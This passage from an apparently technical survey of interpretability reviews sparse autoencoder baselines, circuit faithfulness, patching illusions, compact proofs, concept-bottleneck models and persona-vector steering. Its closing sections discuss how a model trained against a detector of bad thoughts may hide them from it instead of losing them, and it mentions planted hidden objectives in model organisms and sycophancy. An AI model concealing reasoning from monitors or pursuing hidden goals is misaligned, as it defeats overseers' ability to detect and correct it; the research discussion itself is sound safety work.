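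They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them on four measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text and measures how accurately it classifies them, so guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second. These are the results for one popular design, BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs:

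| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fourth measure was automated interpretability, which belongs on the third rung of the ladder because it tests predictions. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini described a feature from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it. Another copy used the description to predict which of 100 further texts would activate the feature. Fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and the best baseline averaged 0.87. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A description can therefore be accurate even when the feature is largely arbitrary. The test does not measure the feature's role in the model.

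The results from Korznikov and colleagues are weaker evidence against SAEs than their conclusion that baselines "match" fully trained SAEs suggests. The main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder came first in editing but lost 0.06 in probing, while the frozen decoder was good at probing and poor at editing. The baselines also learn a lot. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which an SAE with a frozen decoder is free to learn. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for those two measures, and it did clearly worse.

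The soft-frozen decoder is less constrained than its name suggests. A direction that starts at a random vector $r$ can move to $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, so it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature of the model. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of falling within the 0.8 limit of any starting point, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and with fully random directions it was about 0.56. The editing score therefore seems to respond to what the decoder learns, at least at this layer.

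At layer 19, and in a larger Llama model, all the editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the first fact and 1 for preserving the second, an average of 0.5. The tie between trained and random SAEs in these tests therefore means little, because neither did much better than no edit.

In the team's own significance tests, fully trained SAEs also did significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing, across models, layers and designs. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports this more modest claim. An interpretability score of 0.90 looks much less impressive when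 a baseline scores 0.87. The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure.

The gap also has to be larger than the noise in the measurement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests of SAEBench, the standard collection, five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, two single runs have to differ by about

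$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. For probing with one feature, $s$ was 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035. The gap of 0.029 between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder would be too small to trust from single runs. A newer version of the test uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected instead of five, and its threshold is only 0.004.

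Some measures had worse problems than noise. One removes the SAE features most closely tied to one class of text and checks whether a classifier for that class gets worse by more than classifiers for other classes do. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, the score fell as the SAE trained, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Chanin also trained four slightly different SAEs from three random seeds each. On several measures, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Many published improvements to SAEs are about as small as the differences between these four, so a researcher who trains each variant once may be choosing between them more or less at random.

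### Scoring a circuit

To learn whether the model uses something, researchers have to intervene. For a circuit, the usual experiment is to leave the circuit's components alone and disable everything else, often by replacing the other activations with their averages over many prompts. Let $m(S)$ be the model's performance when only the components in $S$ work normally, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component disabled. The normalised faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

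$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose performance is the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong answer. If this difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything disabled and 2.9 for the circuit, then $F(C) = 2.4/3 = 0.8$. $F(C)$ can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. It also depends on how researchers disable components, because setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

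The faithfulness formula usually averages scores over prompts, which can hide large errors. If the full model scores 3 on every prompt, a circuit that scores 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest has the same average. Its faithfulness would be a perfect 1, even though its score differs from the model's by 2 on every prompt.

High faithfulness also doesn't mean that the circuit includes everything relevant. Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, either of which can produce the right answer alone. The circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1, but disabling A in the full model changes nothing because B takes over. A complete circuit has to behave like the model under damage as well. For every set of components $K$ within the circuit, disabling $K$ should have about the same result in both:

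$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(M \setminus K)$$

The circuit {A} fails this test when $K$ is {A}, because removing $K$ leaves nothing in the circuit while the model still has B. The circuit {A, B} passes.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. Researchers count a component as necessary if removing it makes a large difference after they have disabled some suitable set of the others. Disabling components only one at a time would miss both heads in {A, B}, because disabling either head alone makes little difference. Removing either one makes a large difference once the other is disabled, so both belong in the circuit. The number of sets to check doubles with each added component, so researchers can test only some of them for larger circuits.

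In this example, {A} and {B} are equally small and both perfectly faithful, so one researcher might find {A} and stop while another finds {B}. Philosophers of science and statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues raise this problem for the whole field in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), since several circuits can fit the same behaviour. The completeness test resolves the case of two heads, but it can't choose between two accounts of what a complete circuit computes if both imply the same result for every experiment.

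One possible reply is that a network may have more than one correct description. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, give the example of a function that computes $x - x + x$. The function copies its input, and one can correctly credit the copying to either the first $x$ or the last. The reply is reasonable if the descriptions agree about everything the user cares about, but less reassuring if they disagree about an untested input, such as one where head B gives a different answer from head A.

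### When an intervention creates its own effect

Wu and colleagues were responding to a more specific worry about patching. Researchers who think that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1 can patch along that direction alone, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

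Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two values, turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same result a researcher would expect from patching the place where the network stores its input. But the patch produces this result by using the difference in the first value between the two inputs to change the second value, which affects the output through a path the network never uses without patching.

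Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off as John is giving something to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other one. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP that carried the position anyway. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removed:

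$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad d = \text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}$$

A large effect from patching along a direction can be weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Patching along the direction the researchers found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. However, the MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into a vector with only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no influence on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference, by 8%. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

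The same search worked well in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from. Patching the direction it found there removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it. Patching without the part of the direction that the relevant later heads couldn't read still removed 127.5%, and patching the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction faithful. They also found that ROME's edits of single facts were often close to patches of the misleading kind, which may explain why editing succeeds in layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact.

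Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and count the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. But the patch also removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names. The right name was on average about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a reduction of that size would bring this down to roughly 6 times. The percentage would be misleading if the preference were tiny, since halving a tiny preference is easy and changes nothing in practice. Makelov and colleagues add that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component may matter without deciding the answer alone.

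Another objection is that the test rejects good directions. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Patching with the vector rescaled to that length gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the third value passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but it removes it. The misleading direction also passes, because in such a small network the remainder always lies along the same line, so the example doesn't show whether the test is sound.

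Their geometrical point is stronger. Activations can vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so part of a good direction may well have no influence. They also object to a second set of experiments, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction trained this way may only force one particular answer. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with names, which tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

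The two groups still disagree about whether such a pathway is a fact about the network or a product of the patch. Makelov and colleagues expect to find one in almost any MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and they think it implausible that all of these MLPs take part in the exchange. The results with random weights support their view, since a method that finds a mechanism in random weights can't by itself provide good evidence of one in a trained layer.

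### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this argument by testing a method on data they built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, gave each the correct number of features, and counted how many of the true directions it found with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

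When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for every input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

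These activations are simpler than real ones because each direction was present or absent independently of the others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data with correlations and hierarchies, in which some features can be active only when a more general one is. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this data. A TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE explained almost the same share of the variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between the true features and the closest learned ones was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

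Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. It assumes that activations are sums of feature directions, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is less informative. TopK did best on artificial data, but on Gemma, as with the other designs, its frozen versions did nearly as well as the fully trained one. Model organisms are more realistic because researchers plant a flaw in an actual language model. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, auditors had to find a planted hidden objective. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

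### Proofs for small models

The strongest evidence is a mathematical guarantee derived from the interpretation. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote programs, called verifiers, that take a model's weights and use an explanation of how the model works to calculate an accuracy it is certain to reach.

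A verifier can prove how accurate a model is without any explanation by running it on every possible input. This takes 100 million runs if the input is four numbers from 0 to 99, and it is infeasible for a language model. An explanation can shorten the work. If the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, a verifier can check how strongly the model prefers each number to each smaller one, which is 4,950 pairs, and then check the copying separately. However, the resulting bound is looser. A model that is right 99% of the time might get a guarantee of only 90%, because the verifier has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

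*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation, whatever technique produced it. A more faithful explanation leaves less out, so it gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. The computation has to be counted because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. But they couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, which add up from one step to the next. Suppose ten parts of a calculation each contain an unexplained error of up to 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, as if all ten pointed the same way. If the errors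 were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 0.3. In a large network with many such errors, the worst-case total soon becomes so large that the guarantee is worthless.

This kind of proof would also be of limited use to a safety team. It bounds accuracy over a distribution of inputs, so it gives no assurance about the rare inputs that matter most for safety. To cover those, researchers would have to define mathematically what counts as dangerous, then prove a result that holds for every input.

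Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is pursuing a similar plan. It wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and wants developers to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. An estimate lacks the certainty of a proof, and training the model to lower it would put the estimator under the pressure that the tech tree describes, because the estimate could fall without the model becoming safer. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under that pressure.

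## Interpreting after training or during development

ARC's plan would have developers use an interpretation of a model while they are still training it. Most of the techniques described so far apply to finished models. The usual labels for this difference are "intrinsic", for interpretability built into a model, and "post hoc", for methods that come afterwards, though researchers disagree about what "afterwards" refers to.

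### Two meanings of "post hoc"

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) calls an explanation post hoc if it requires an extra operation after the model has made its prediction. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* uses the term for methods that researchers apply after training. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) combines the two definitions, using the term for methods that come after both training and inference (running the model on an input).

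Søgaard traces the ambiguity of "post hoc" to the difference between local and global methods. A local method such as integrated gradients explains an output, so "post hoc" means the explanation comes after the output. A global method such as a probe has its own parameters, and "post hoc" means researchers fit them in a separate phase after training. A taxonomy that uses both distinctions therefore gives "post hoc" two meanings, which he considers strictly inconsistent.

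The two meanings, after training and after an output, can conflict. A developer who pauses training halfway and computes integrated gradients for one output is working after that output but before the end of training. A probe that checks a user's request before the model replies works after training but before any output.

Papers also define "intrinsic" differently. In *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), a method is intrinsic if the model's parameters and the explanations develop together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) instead requires the explanation to be part of the model's computation, and gives attention weights as an example. An ordinary transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, but it is not trained to produce them as explanations. A researcher who reads them from a trained model is using an intrinsic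 method by the pathology definition, even though all of the interpretation happens after training.

The pathology taxonomy also treats timing as independent of whether a method needs access to the model's internals. Søgaard had already pointed out that the two are not independent. Intrinsic methods require joint training with a particular architecture, so a method that works on any model can't be intrinsic.

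His hardest cases fall between the two classes. For example, researchers might train a probe alongside the model during the last epoch, the final pass through the training data. The probe develops with the model only briefly, and it is unclear how long the overlap would have to be for the probe to count as intrinsic.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a real example. It estimates how much a training example $z$ helped with a test example $z'$. When the optimiser takes a small step of size $\eta$ on $z$, the weights change by $-\eta\,\nabla \ell(w, z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The loss on $z'$ then changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla \ell(w, z)\cdot\nabla \ell(w, z')$. TracIn adds up these estimated improvements over checkpoints, the copies of the weights $w_i$ that developers save during training:

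$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(w_i, z)\cdot\nabla \ell(w_i, z')$$

Suppose the two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1) at an early checkpoint, and (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3) at the end. With a step size of 0.1, the early checkpoint contributes 0.4 and the final one contributes nothing. Someone with only the finished model would conclude that the training example was irrelevant.

TracIn is neither intrinsic nor an analysis of the trained model. Researchers can run it after training without changing the model, but it depends on weights from earlier in training that the finished model no longer has.

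### A timeline of development

A timeline avoids forcing such methods into one of two classes. It also shows what developers can still change when they get the result.

| Point in development | Example of a technique | What developers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Data and architecture | Labelling the training data with concepts and adding a concept layer | Almost everything |
| Training objective | Interpreting the model that supplies the reward | What training rewards |
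| Checkpoints | TracIn | The rest of the training run |
| Finished model | Training a sparse autoencoder | Whether to release the model, and any further training |
| Individual outputs in use | Running a probe before each action | That action |

Work done before training counts as interpretability only if it concerns a model. One taxonomy that Søgaard reviewed included a "pre-model" category for analysing data, and he objected that such analysis doesn't refer to a model. Concept labels do concern a model when its architecture contains a layer that has to predict them.

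At the next point, researchers can study the objective itself, which for language models often comes from a reward model. Most interpretability tools expect a network that chooses among tokens, but a reward model produces a single number. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts the tools by measuring everything along the reward model's final weight vector $w_r$. If $h$ is the last activation, the reward is

$$r = w_r \cdot h$$

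Apart from a final rescaling, $h$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so researchers can work out how much each component added to the reward. The library's developers tested it on two reward models with 8 billion parameters, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If an auditor finds that a component rewards length rather than quality, developers can correct this before another model learns from the reward.

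*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that run while an AI agent, a system that acts by calling software tools, is working. One probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool at the current step, and another predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. Both use SAE features from the agent's state before it acts. Researchers fit the probes on a model that is already trained, but an operator gets a new result at every step. Classifying a technique by timing can therefore require two entries, one for when researchers build it and one for when someone uses it.

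### Concept bottlenecks

The concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the basic design for building concepts into a network. One part of the network turns the input $x$ into scores for named concepts, and another predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$x \;\to\; c \;\to\; y$$

Training needs a label for every concept and for the answer. One loss penalizes concept scores that differ from their labels, and the other penalizes wrong answers.

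A classifier might identify a species of bird by doubling the score for "yellow belly" and subtracting the score for "long beak". If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.7. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is long can change the 0.1 to 1, which lowers the total to 0.8. Because the total depends only on these two scores, no separate experiment is needed to find out whether the classifier uses the concepts.

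The scores may still carry information about things other than the concepts they are named for, a problem called concept leakage. For example, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 for "yellow belly" could encode information about the background of the photograph. Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training the second part of the network on the true concept labels rather than on the first part's predictions, so the second part never learned to use this extra information.

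A fixed list of concepts also can't describe everything in a picture or a text. In 2024, when Ismail and colleagues extended bottlenecks to generative models, they added a channel for unnamed concepts and an extra loss to discourage overlap with the named ones.

### Making the connections sparse

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have no list of concepts. Gao and colleagues kept the connections few by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training update. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept.

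They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 while every other node was fixed at its average activation. In the reverse experiment, disabling the few nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance.

One circuit determines whether a list in the code should close with one bracket or two. An early layer detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will stop recognising nested lists when they get long. Gao and colleagues found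 this mistake both in the model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

A prediction this specific is good evidence for the explanation, but the group interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they chose tasks that looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the automatic method had left in. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

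A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of the weights in dense models.

Weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its capability and interpretability, but the group had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

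They don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier, so they suggest using them to study dense models. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other type. A second experiment, on ending lines of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

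A bridged model is built to be interpretable, but using it to explain the dense model is post hoc interpretation. Researchers still have to test whether the two models compute their answers in the same way, as they would with a transcoder.

### A concept layer in a language model

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the bottleneck idea to a language model. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens, so they had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into their library of concepts, and trained a smaller annotator to label the rest of the data.

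The body of Steerling-8B is a transformer, which produces an activation $h$ as usual. The concept layer then splits $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of directions for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The final step of the model is linear, so the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

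$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the vector for that token. If the concept "cooking" has an activation of 0.9 and its direction has a product of 2 with the vector for "oven", it contributes exactly 1.8 to the score for "oven". An SAE can give a similar sum for an ordinary model, but only with an error, and the model never used the SAE's directions in training.

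The labels apply to passages, so they don't indicate which word expresses a concept. The developers therefore combine the predicted probabilities $k_t$ for the individual tokens into a probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give a combined value of 0.75. The training objective compares this value with the label. Other terms in the objective encourage the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them.

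The model also learns to fill in text hidden by a special mask token. This token is a better baseline for integrated gradients because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. Researchers often use a vector of zeros as the baseline for ordinary language models, although those models never learned what such a vector means.

### Whether faithfulness has to be built in

Madsen and colleagues use these features to argue against post hoc methods in general. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so it doesn't push a model to develop parts that people can name or to respond sensibly when part of the input is missing. Post hoc methods assume that such structure exists and try to recover it. Madsen and colleagues accept that this can succeed in principle, but they argue that ordinary training can't guarantee it.

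They also point out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation may depend on which one a training run happened to produce. This matters more to someone who wants a general theory of how networks solve a task than to a company that has already chosen a model to release and only needs an account of that one. Building in a concept layer doesn't remove the problem, because even with the same list of named concepts in every run, two runs could still credit the same output to different concepts.

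The developers acknowledge that the guarantee is also narrower than "inherently interpretable" suggests. The layer comes after the transformer, so it shows exactly how "cooking" affected the score for "oven" but not how the transformer detected that the text was about cooking. Researchers need the same post hoc methods to explain that step as they do for any other model.

The guarantee doesn't always produce a readable explanation. After the final stage of training, the concept layer accounted for 89% of the size of the contributions to a prediction, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each token. The developers tried removing the remainder $\varepsilon$, which would have forced everything through the concept layer, but the model's capability fell so much that they kept the remainder.

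Weight-sparse transformers have too much overhead for frontier models. This is the usual objection to built-in methods, but it fits the results for Steerling-8B less well. Steerling-8B's concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters, and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model with the same concept library. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, and report that it adds a small overhead that stays fixed as compute grows.

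That estimate is rough because the concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter body. This puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes improvement with scale look faster than it is. The fitted curves for ordinary language models even imply that models with a concept layer would eventually reach a lower loss than models without one. The developers' best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. These results give no sign that the concept layer raises loss more as models grow, but they don't measure the effect precisely.

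Comparisons with other models reflect differences in data and compute as well as the effect of interpretability on performance. The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the mean of 57.8 for six open models of similar size, which ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. The version that follows instructions averaged 33.6, about 26% below the mean of 45.4 for five such models, which ranged from 27.9 to 55.4. The other models had used at least twice as much compute for their original training, and may also have had better training in following instructions.

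The reply about cost therefore does not hold for every built-in method. A concept layer looks affordable at 8 billion parameters, but all the evidence comes from the company that sells the approach, and nobody has published a test at frontier scale or with the long reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use. A concept layer costs less than a weight-sparse network partly because it explains much less. No 2026 result shows that developers can make the whole computation of a capable model readable at an acceptable cost.

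### Watching structure form

Researchers can also study a model during development by applying the same measurement to many checkpoints. The small transformer that learned modular addition is a well-known example. It first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones, then much later suddenly became accurate on those too. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out its Fourier-based procedure in 2023 and measured how much of it was present at each checkpoint. The procedure had been developing gradually long before the sudden improvement, while the model still relied on memorised answers.

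They could do this only because they already knew what the finished model had learned. Looking for unknown structure in an unfinished model is harder, since the concepts worth measuring may not have formed yet. A developer can avoid this difficulty by choosing the concepts beforehand.

Madsen and colleagues saved a checkpoint of Steerling-8B every 50 billion tokens and ran four interpretability measures on each. After a slight early dip, the concept layer's share of each prediction rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The amount of information shared by the named and unnamed concepts stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third. Over the second half of training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak.

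The developers noticed both problems during the run but expected them to go away, so they continued. Afterwards they traced both to a schedule that hid more and more of the text as training went on, until the model had too little context to learn from. The overlap between concepts also grew because the model was by then relying more on its own predicted concepts than on the labels.

The developers changed the schedule and the penalty for overlap during a further 150 billion tokens of training. The MMLU score recovered and the overlap fell by 19%, but the overlap rose above its earlier level when they then trained the model to follow instructions. They are unsure why. A reading from one checkpoint can therefore be out of date after the next stage of training, even for a property that developers built into the model.

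### Using interpretability to shape training

Developers can also use their findings to change what a model learns. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure starts from a written description of a trait and obtains activations with and without the trait. Researchers then take the difference of means, as for other steering vectors, and choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

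The same vector can be used at several points on the timeline. Operators can use it to monitor a model or suppress a trait in its answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit two finished open models and learn what training had produced. For example, it compared the traits that came naturally to a model acting as a clinician with those that experts considered desirable, and the two matched for 16 of 17 traits.

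Developers can also use persona vectors to prevent a trait from developing. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on useful data that would also make it more sycophantic. In preventative steering, developers add the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model more sycophantic during fine-tuning, the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data.

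A simplified case shows why. Let $u$ be how far the model's own weights move an activation along the sycophancy direction, and suppose the data fits best when the total is 3. If developers add $\alpha$ during training, the loss is

$$(u + \alpha - 3)^2$$

Without steering, training moves $u$ from 0 to 3. With $\alpha = 3$, the loss is zero at $u = 0$, so training does not change $u$, and the trait is absent once the developers remove the vector. With $\alpha = 2$, training moves $u$ to 1, and with $\alpha = 5$ it moves $u$ to −2, a tendency in the opposite direction.

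In real fine-tuning, the data may favour a different strength for each example, and a model might become sycophantic through changes that the vector doesn't capture. The audit of open models doesn't settle whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning. Preventative steering raises the same concern, since developers may compute the vector before training changes the model.

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire proposed a broader approach, which it calls "intentional design", in a post by Thomas McGrath. Developers would use interpretability to predict what a model will learn from each piece of training data, then intervene so that it learns only what they want. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, presents the approach as a complement to reverse engineering finished models.

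The simplest version would remove the part of each training update that points along an unwanted concept's direction. Goodfire says this eventually fails if the data requires the concept, because the model finds another way to express it. In the example above, blocking changes to $u$ would leave the loss at 9, so training would still favour any other change that lowered it. Preventative steering removes the pressure to make such changes by supplying the missing 3.

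*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training probes to recognise factually correct claims and using their scores as a reward. A second model then learns to make claims that the probes rate as correct. The researchers argue that very simple probes on existing features limit what the reward can express and need fewer labelled examples.

### When training makes a signal less informative

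Critics object that optimising a model against an interpretability technique eventually ruins the technique. The LessWrong discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* uses the example of a detector for bad thoughts. Penalising whatever the detector finds may remove the thoughts or only hide them from the detector.

After a model has been trained against a detector, a clean result from that detector is much weaker evidence that the unwanted behaviour is absent. Suppose this training removes the behaviour in six models out of ten and only hides it in the other four. The detector gives a clean result for all ten, so a developer who relies on it can't tell which models are safe. Before the training, it might have found the behaviour in most of them.

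Defenders of Goodfire's approach answer that developers would use interpretability to choose which parts of an update to apply, not to reward the model for scoring well on a detector. The participant who described this difference wasn't sure it was enough. Goodfire's remark about removing a direction from updates suggests that it isn't enough by itself, because a model can change how it represents a concept so that the detector misses it, even when nobody penalises the detector's reading. Preventative steering may avoid more of the problem, but developers who steer with a vector should still be cautious about using the same vector to check the result.

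*Features as Rewards* is more exposed to the objection because it uses the probe's score as the reward. Developers can reduce the risk by having the probe read a separate model whose weights stay fixed. The model in training then can't rearrange the activations that the probe reads, but it can still learn to write false claims that the probe rates highly. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful for safety. That participant gave compassion in the human brain as the example and took no position on Goodfire or on language models.

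A similar objection applies to built-in interpretability, because Steerling-8B's developers also train it on interpretability signals. A checkpoint from late in its original training run responded poorly to steering, and about a third of the rarer concepts never became active at any steering strength. The developers then trained the model to activate a concept whenever they added that concept's direction, and steering improved. But a strong response to the added direction is now partly a result of this training, so it is weaker evidence that the model represents the concept that way in ordinary text.

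A concept layer has an advantage over an external detector because the model's output depends on the concept scores. The model can't produce scores that look right and then bypass them without affecting its predictions. However, the scores can still carry other information, and the model can still rely on the unnamed concepts. To look for either problem, developers need methods that they haven't used in training and that differ enough from the training methods to make different mistakes.

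## Classifying real techniques on all five axes

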